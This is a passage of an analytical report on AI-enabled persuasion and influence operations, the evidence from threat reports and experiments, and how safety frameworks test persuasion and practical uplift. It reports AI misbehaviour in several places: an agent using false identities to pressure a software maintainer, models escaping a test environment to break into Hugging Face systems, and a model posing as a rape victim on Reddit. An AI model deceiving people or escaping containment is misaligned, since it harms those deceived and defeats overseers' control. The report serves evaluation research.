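| Russian front think tank | Writing reports to superiors | Schools in Peru, then news outlets and politicians | 5 |
| Iranian false bylines | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Readers of about a dozen online outlets | 4 |
| French advertising agency | Writing and formatting articles for its own sites | Few genuine readers | 2 |

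Among these operations, those with wider reach used AI less for their public material. Three selected cases can't establish a trend, but they show why a campaign's category doesn't measure what AI added to it.

The Russian operators used an invented persona to run a research organisation called the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports about their work, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents.

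One of those reports led OpenAI to the incident with the widest reach. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one of the events, a Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

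This is good evidence of reach, because outsiders can check most of the chain, but much weaker evidence of persuasion. The politician may have held the same view before hearing of the school, in which case the story only gave them an occasion to express it. Nobody measured whether Peruvians or Poles came to think worse of Ukraine.

The operators' own reports are a poor guide to the rest. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Much of the text the model wrote was therefore meant to persuade the operators' own superiors. Using the model may also have harmed the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that using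 AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

In the Iranian operation, ChatGPT polished long articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering them to editors. OpenAI judged the operation's reach by counting publications, and found almost 100 articles under seven false names between July 2025 and October 2026. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI describing the outlets as small and medium-sized, with most covering international affairs. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operators also generated batches of political comments, which drew little engagement.

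Each pitch was an attempt to persuade an editor, and publication is a behavioural outcome that anyone can check. But the count leaves out rejected pitches, includes no comparison with pitches written without AI, and doesn't show how many people read the articles.

The French case is closest to the automated production that many people fear. Shivam reports in *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* that the agency had about 70 fake local news sites, matching X accounts for nearly all of them, and more than 250 other accounts for commenting. Anthropic found at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The operators asked Claude for a fixed format, exact lengths and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the output automatically. Claude also rewrote the same story for readers with different politics and added political angles to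 neutral stories.

Most of the articles attracted little genuine engagement. Anthropic put the campaign in Category 2 because it found no significant spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. AI helped the agency write articles, but that gain is hard to express as operational uplift because nobody knows how many the agency would have produced with human writers or older software.

Models also help with smaller tasks. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins across several platforms, extract usernames, format data for worksheets and polish work reports. A persuasion experiment would not measure any of this help, which may determine how many accounts one person can run.

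### One outlet before and after it adopted AI

Wack and colleagues (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared articles that a state-backed outlet published before and after it began using generative AI partway through its campaign, which gave them a baseline that the threat reports lack. According to the summary in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), the outlet published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

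As with the fifty leaflets written in an hour, the operational uplift is in volume, and there is little sign that individual articles became more or less persuasive. The evidence on volume is weaker than the evidence on persuasiveness, because an outlet that adopts AI may also hire staff, receive more money or react to a busy period of news, any of which could raise output in the same months. A comparison with similar outlets that did not adopt AI would help rule out these other causes.

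The survey experiment avoids that problem by showing people the articles directly, but its failure to detect a loss doesn't show that there was none. It also measures only how people respond to an article once they see it. If the outlet doubled its output but the same readers each read as many articles as before, the extra articles would have had no effect.

### What the threat reports miss

A developer can only report the operations it detects and chooses to publish. Anthropic described its September cases as the most notable and novel it had identified, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Routine misuse is therefore probably more common and less inventive than such reports suggest.

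OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. A company that sees only the translation requests might mistake propaganda work for ordinary translation. If the operators run an open model on their own computers, no developer has a log of their requests.

Skilful operators are presumably harder to catch. If developers caught 60 of 90 clumsy campaigns and 2 of 10 skilful ones, skilful campaigns would make up 10% of the total but only about 3% of those caught. Anyone who estimated the danger from published cases would then underestimate it, even if every report was accurate.

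Early intervention has a similar effect. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that, for the 2026 American midterm elections, OpenAI set up a team to examine prompts its systems had automatically flagged and to try to stop operations before they gained traction. If the company bans an operator in the first week, the campaign's small audience may result from the ban rather than the quality of the posts.

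The number of takedowns also depends on how hard people look for operations. Myers reports that Meta and other platforms have scaled back their trust and safety teams, and that the Trump administration dismantled the government teams that had combated efforts to disrupt voting. A fall in takedowns after such cuts could mean fewer operations or fewer investigators. These biases don't all run in the same direction, so the published cases are evidence of what operators have done with AI, but not of how often they do it or how well it usually works.

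### Why large laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

Conversations with AI systems have moved opinions by around 10 points in experiments, but nobody has documented a comparable effect from a real campaign. There are at least four possible reasons. People may not pay attention to AI persuaders, researchers may be unable to measure the effects, few campaigns may be using AI as the experiments did, or the effects may shrink outside the laboratory. More than one of these explanations could be true, and each has different implications for how concerning a more persuasive model would be.

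Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to win their time. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 when the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $100,000 would persuade roughly 1,300 to 2,100 voters instead of 1,000. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the trivial price of generating a conversation would suggest.

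The attention argument applies better to some persuaders than to others. ChatGPT has about a billion users, according to Myers, and they already give it their attention. An outside campaign can't easily use that attention, since it has to bring people to its own chatbot or get its posts in front of them. A company that made its own popular assistant argue for something would already have its users' attention.

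Simon also argues that changing a view someone already holds is harder than getting their attention. The experiments offer less support for this claim. In the largest British study, people who initially disagreed changed their views more than the average participant, though many may not have held those views strongly.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives a best guess that current AI systems are somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to the apparently low reach, prevalence and impact of AI persuasion in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain about this estimate.

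The two differ partly because they define persuasion differently. Linch counts mass persuasion, relationship-building and capturing attention as persuasive abilities, so a system that nobody listens to is a weaker persuader. On Simon's narrower definition, the same system could still be an excellent persuader. An evaluator who wants to predict a campaign's effect needs to know both a model's reach and how well it persuades people who are listening, but should not treat low reach as evidence that it would fail to persuade them. Low prevalence is even weaker evidence of inability, because it may only mean that few people have tried.

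Linch also describes a case that counts against the idea that effects shrink outside the laboratory. In an internal OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers from Zurich then covertly ran a similar model on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions, and it reached the 98th percentile of real users. The model posted under false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, because malicious operators would lie too.

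The two percentiles come from different scoring methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more persuasive the model was on a real forum. The forum's users had also come to have their opinions challenged, so the model didn't have to win their attention. The case does show that a model can change the minds of people who aren't paid to listen, and that ethical rules may cause laboratory studies to underestimate persuasive effects as well as overestimate them.

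Limited use plausibly explains why at least the most ambitious kind of campaign has had no visible effect on politics. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Experiments find the largest effects in long conversations with the people being persuaded, but none of the three operations above relied mainly on these. Such conversations may work just as well outside the laboratory and still have no visible political effect if campaigns use their models to write articles and memos instead.

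Even a successful campaign's effect would be hard to measure. Even if one adult in twenty talked with its chatbot, average national opinion might rise by only about 0.65 points on a 100-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, two ordinary polls of 1,000 people could easily differ by 2.6 points by chance. Pollsters would need about 33,000 people in each poll for an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would still have to show that the campaign, rather than that month's news, had caused it.

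Of the four explanations, attention and little use have the best support so far. Measurement is almost certainly poor, but that only explains why we wouldn't see a modest effect and isn't evidence that one exists. The evidence that effects fail to transfer is mostly indirect, since few researchers have run comparable experiments outside paid surveys.

A field experiment could measure separately how many people talk to a persuasive chatbot and how much of its laboratory effect carries over outside the laboratory. A town could invite a random half of its residents to discuss the bus lane with a chatbot that argues for it, then survey everyone. Suppose average support is 0.4 points higher among those invited, and the invitation itself changed nobody's mind. If 5% accepted, each conversation raised support by an average of 8 points (0.4 divided by 0.05), so the effect carried over well but few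 people took part. If 50% accepted, the average gain was only 0.8 points, and most of the laboratory effect had disappeared.

Measuring a difference of 0.4 points would require a very large town. A smaller study could randomise people after they had accepted, giving half of them a neutral conversation. With the same spread of answers, about 220 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 8 points, and the acceptance rate would measure attention separately.

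### Persuasion as one step in an operation

Population averages are also the wrong measure when an operation needs to persuade only one person. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had used false identities to press a software maintainer, someone who looks after a shared program and decides which changes go into it. Pressing the maintainer was an attempt at persuasion, but it depended on the practical work of running false identities.

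A single incident shows that an agent may try such a tactic, but not how often agents do so or how often maintainers give in. Evaluating such incidents also requires a different outcome measure from the one used in most persuasion experiments. The relevant outcome is whether the maintainer accepts a change, and a tired volunteer may do that without being convinced of anything.

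## Whether evaluations should test both together

The agent that pressured a software maintainer used both persuasion and practical work in the same operation. Developers and regulators mostly assess the two separately when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and some of their frameworks leave out persuasion.

### Where developers and regulators assess each kind of help

Google DeepMind sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm.

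Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still describes its manipulation level as exploratory. It has separate levels for help with cyberattacks and with CBRN weapons, but none for manipulation and practical help combined. The manipulation level covers behaviour as well as belief. But if someone acts because a model gave them a bus timetable, the model hasn't manipulated them, so neither the manipulation level nor the cyber and CBRN levels cover that influence.

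Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the critical levels poses an acceptable risk, so a model just below two of them would pass. Google also sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may soon reach a critical level. These can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores, so staff could consider capabilities in combination, but the framework has no instruction to do so.

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the highest persuasion level in OpenAI's original framework, which already included action because it described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it dropped the category.

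OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

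Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the clearer risk categories and others criticised the removal of persuasion as a category. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for excluding persuasion when it is considered alone, since public opinion usually changes gradually and opponents can respond. The exclusion is harder to defend when persuasion is one step towards a harm that the framework tracks.

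The framework partly accounts for this in a research category called Long-range Autonomy. This is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or help. If a model reaches a high level in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own in this way. It does not require a test of how much the persuasion added, and the category does not cover human users who receive both kinds of help.

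In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match Californian and European rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, and recommends safeguards and monitoring after release, not only checks beforehand. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Model Spec, revised in October, includes human agency among its values, but that models do not yet fully follow the spec.

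In August 2026, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify a new model. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will include persuasion again.

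In spring 2025, Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had thresholds for help with CBRN weapons and for AI research, but none for persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* noted at the time that similar frameworks at other companies also left out persuasion. Later versions of Anthropic's policy may differ, and a company can study persuasion without making it a condition of release, as OpenAI says it does.

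The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of human control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the code into practice. Under the draft, the developer always assesses all four risks and may release a model only if it finds each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. The assessment of overall risk could cover the case where a model both persuades and equips the same person, but the draft doesn't describe an experiment to measure this.

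The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also separates "human uplift studies", which measure how much AI helps users, from "human-impact studies", which measure how AI affects them. None of Google's framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or METR's draft requires measuring both in the same trial.

### The case for testing them together

The effects of persuasion and practical help may multiply, as in the earlier blood-donation example. Suppose a developer would add safeguards to any model that at least tripled attendance at the session. In separate tests, a model doubles the share of residents who are willing to come and doubles the share who are able to. Either change alone would only double attendance, so neither test would lead the developer to add safeguards. If willingness and ability are independent, the two changes together quadruple attendance.

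The developer could avoid this problem without a joint trial by lowering both limits to 1.73, since two gains of that size multiply to just under 3. But a model that doubled ability and persuaded nobody would then fail, even though it only doubled attendance. The lower limits also work only if willingness and ability are independent, and an AI system that both persuades people and helps them act in one conversation can make them dependent.

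For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 residents are willing to attend, 20 are able to, and 4 are both, so 4 attend. An assistant makes 20 more residents willing and 20 more able. If it gives practical help regardless of who is willing, 16 attend, four times the original number. If it persuades people first and then gives the same amount of help only to those who are willing, 28 attend, seven times the original number. Separate tests of willingness and ability would give identical results in both cases, because the assistant makes the same number of people willing and the same number able.

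An assistant that can both persuade people and give them practical help may do worse than separate tests predict. If it pushes too hard, people may stop trusting its directions, or leave before it gives them any. Time spent arguing may also leave less for practical help. The direction of the effect is unknown, because the AI experiments had no help-only group. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says that Google DeepMind plans to study how agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to take actions itself, affect manipulation.

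People who already agree with a cause may need only practical help, and a survey of attitudes would miss its effect on them, as the petition experiments suggest. This is a reason to measure what people do, but it doesn't require joint testing. Researchers could recruit people who already support blood donation, give half of them practical help from an AI system that doesn't argue for donating, and count how many in each group come to donate. A joint trial would add information about people who start out undecided and then need practical help.

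A broader argument is that evaluators should measure the whole route to an outcome, since success at one step may not carry over to the next. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts these results and argues that evaluations should measure how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a specified harm. Its other example is that AI can write propaganda in bulk without supplying an audience for it.

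Testing the whole route could also make AI look less dangerous, by showing that a large gain at one stage makes little difference to the result. Such a test should include persuasion only if someone's willingness could change along the way. The laboratory participants had already agreed to do the work, so the gap between their plans and their results was a matter of practical skill.

### The case for keeping them apart

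Separate tests make it easier to diagnose a problem. If attendance rises after residents talk to an assistant that both argues and gives directions, the developer can't tell whether to make it argue less or give fewer directions. This is a serious weakness in a trial with only two groups, but the four-arm design avoids it by also testing arguments and directions separately.

Evaluators may also need different thresholds for the two kinds of risk, because the harms develop differently. Google recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its manipulation, cyber and CBRN levels, but for different reasons. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and society to have some defences, while for CBRN it stresses how hard it is to build defences against some threats. A single combined score would hide these differences in speed and available defences.

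A developer can test persuasion and operational uplift together without combining them into one score. It can keep a separate threshold for each and use the joint result to decide how far below them a model should stay. It can also use the joint test to check whether safeguards designed for one kind of help still work in a conversation that contains both.

Measuring the interaction in a joint trial takes many participants, about 1,960 in the blood-donation example. But a developer may only want to know whether the total effect exceeds a limit, which takes fewer. With a limit of 10 percentage points, about 350 people, split between a combined group and a control group, would give an 80% chance of showing that the example's 20-point gain exceeded it.

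The smaller trial could detect a worrying effect but couldn't show what caused it. It would also need more participants to show that a weaker model's effect was below 10 points. If the true effect were 5 points, it would need about 760 participants for an 80% chance of showing this.

The ethical objection is harder to answer, because a study that combined persuasion with practical help for a dangerous act might leave participants both more willing and more able to commit it. Telling them the truth afterwards might not undo the change in willingness, and it wouldn't remove what they had learned. Separate tests don't combine these effects. Participants who plan as a fictional attacker practise a task without anyone trying to make them want the outcome, and a model that argues about public policy may change participants' opinions but doesn't equip them to hurt anyone.

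Researchers can avoid this by using a lawful, harmless act, such as handing in a form to support a bus lane. Participants would still need to consent to an attempt to persuade them, and they should be able to withdraw their forms afterwards. If the forms affect a real decision, the trial also involves other residents, who never agreed to it. Researchers could use a consultation with no binding result, or tell the council which forms came from the trial.

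But results from a harmless task may not predict results from a dangerous one. King reports that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another, even though the study covered only lawful topics. People also have moral and legal reasons to refuse a harmful act, and those reasons don't apply to a topic such as a bus lane. Google is looking for ethical ways to test more serious subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, and it separately tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism. For the most dangerous acts, separate tests will probably remain the only defensible way to study people.

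### Three ways to test

The three options below are this report's own analysis, not proposals by a developer or regulator, although CSIS's recommendation to measure distance to harm is close to the end-to-end option. The sample size for the combined trial assumes effects like those in the blood-donation example.

| Option | What it would detect | What it would miss | Cost | Decision it could inform |
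|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests only | Large changes in belief or ability | Effects that appear only when one system does both | Two kinds of study that developers already run | Whether a model has reached an existing threshold and which safeguard to improve |
| Separate tests plus a combined arm on a harmless task | Whether the combined effect is larger or smaller than the separate effects predict | Responses to harmful acts and effects that take months to develop | About 2,000 participants and a real task to organise | How far below the separate thresholds a model should stay |
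| End-to-end scenario tests | Whether an AI agent can complete an operation and where it fails | The separate contribution of persuasion, unless researchers repeat the test without it | A secure environment, role players and many runs | Which accounts, tools and permissions an agent should have |

Developers could keep persuasion and operational tests separate and still check whether a model gave one kind of help during a test of the other. Persuasion studies could include a quiz on practical facts, which would show whether a model that was supposed to argue had also given people practical information, such as where to go. Task trials could ask participants before and after whether they would do the work unpaid, which would show whether the help had made them more willing. Both changes would add a few minutes per participant.

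Testing persuasion and operational uplift separately would miss an assistant that gives practical help only to people it has just convinced. But separate tests suit the frequent checks developers make before a release, especially when a model is far below every threshold. If a model has almost no effect on either people's willingness or their ability to cause harm, a dangerous combined effect is possible but unlikely.

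Researchers need to draw all four arms from the same group of people and run them at the same time. If they ran only the combined arm and compared it with older persuasion and task studies, the participants, baselines and outcomes would differ. They could also add a fifth arm, in which the assistant decides when to argue and when to give directions. If more people hand in forms in that arm than in the scripted combined arm, the assistant may be matching its help to each person. Longer or livelier conversations could also explain the gap, so researchers would have to check the transcripts.

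Developers could use the result to set a safety margin. Suppose the results from the separate arms imply that attendance will be four times as high, but it is five times as high in the combined arm. The combined effect is 1.25 times the prediction. A developer with a limit of 3 could require the product of the two separate gains to be no more than 2.4, since 2.4 times 1.25 is 3. One bus-lane trial would be a weak basis for a margin on a very different task, so researchers would need to repeat it with several harmless acts and see how much the ratio varies.

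A combined trial is too slow to repeat for every update. OpenAI already divides its tests into automated evaluations, which it runs on every model the framework covers, and "deep dives", which provide further evidence. A combined trial would fit as a deep dive when a model approaches a threshold or gains the ability to act for its users. Its result should be a reason to look more closely or widen the margin, but not enough by itself to block a release.

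In an end-to-end test, researchers could tell an AI agent to organise a park clean-up in a closed simulation. The agent would have to persuade a reluctant official to lend the site, recruit volunteers, and send them the right time and place. Some runs could start with volunteers who had already agreed, and others with the site and directions already arranged. If the agent succeeded only when the volunteers had already agreed, persuasion would be its weak point.

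Such a test could reveal problems that shorter tests miss, such as an agent that recruits volunteers well but books the wrong day. It could also show whether the agent resorts to deception when a polite request fails. But each run takes a lot of work, so researchers may complete only a few. If the agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Role players who are paid to consider a request may also be easier to recruit than busy neighbours. Using language models to play the neighbours raises the same doubts as using other simulated people.

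More realism would also make the test riskier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS argues that after such failures, tests should not perfectly reproduce real settings, and that evaluators should disclose what their tests leave out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company no longer relies on isolation alone to contain its most capable models, and also monitors them. An agent that can write to strangers needs at least as many safeguards, so a first version of the test should use consenting role players and accounts that can't send messages outside it.

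The combined arm is the best next experiment. It would use a harmless act to test whether the two effects multiply, which is the main assumption behind joint testing. Until several such trials agree, regulators would have little basis for requiring one of these trials before every release. They could instead ask developers to explain, in the overall risk assessment, why a model just below two thresholds would still be safe if it gave one person both kinds of help.
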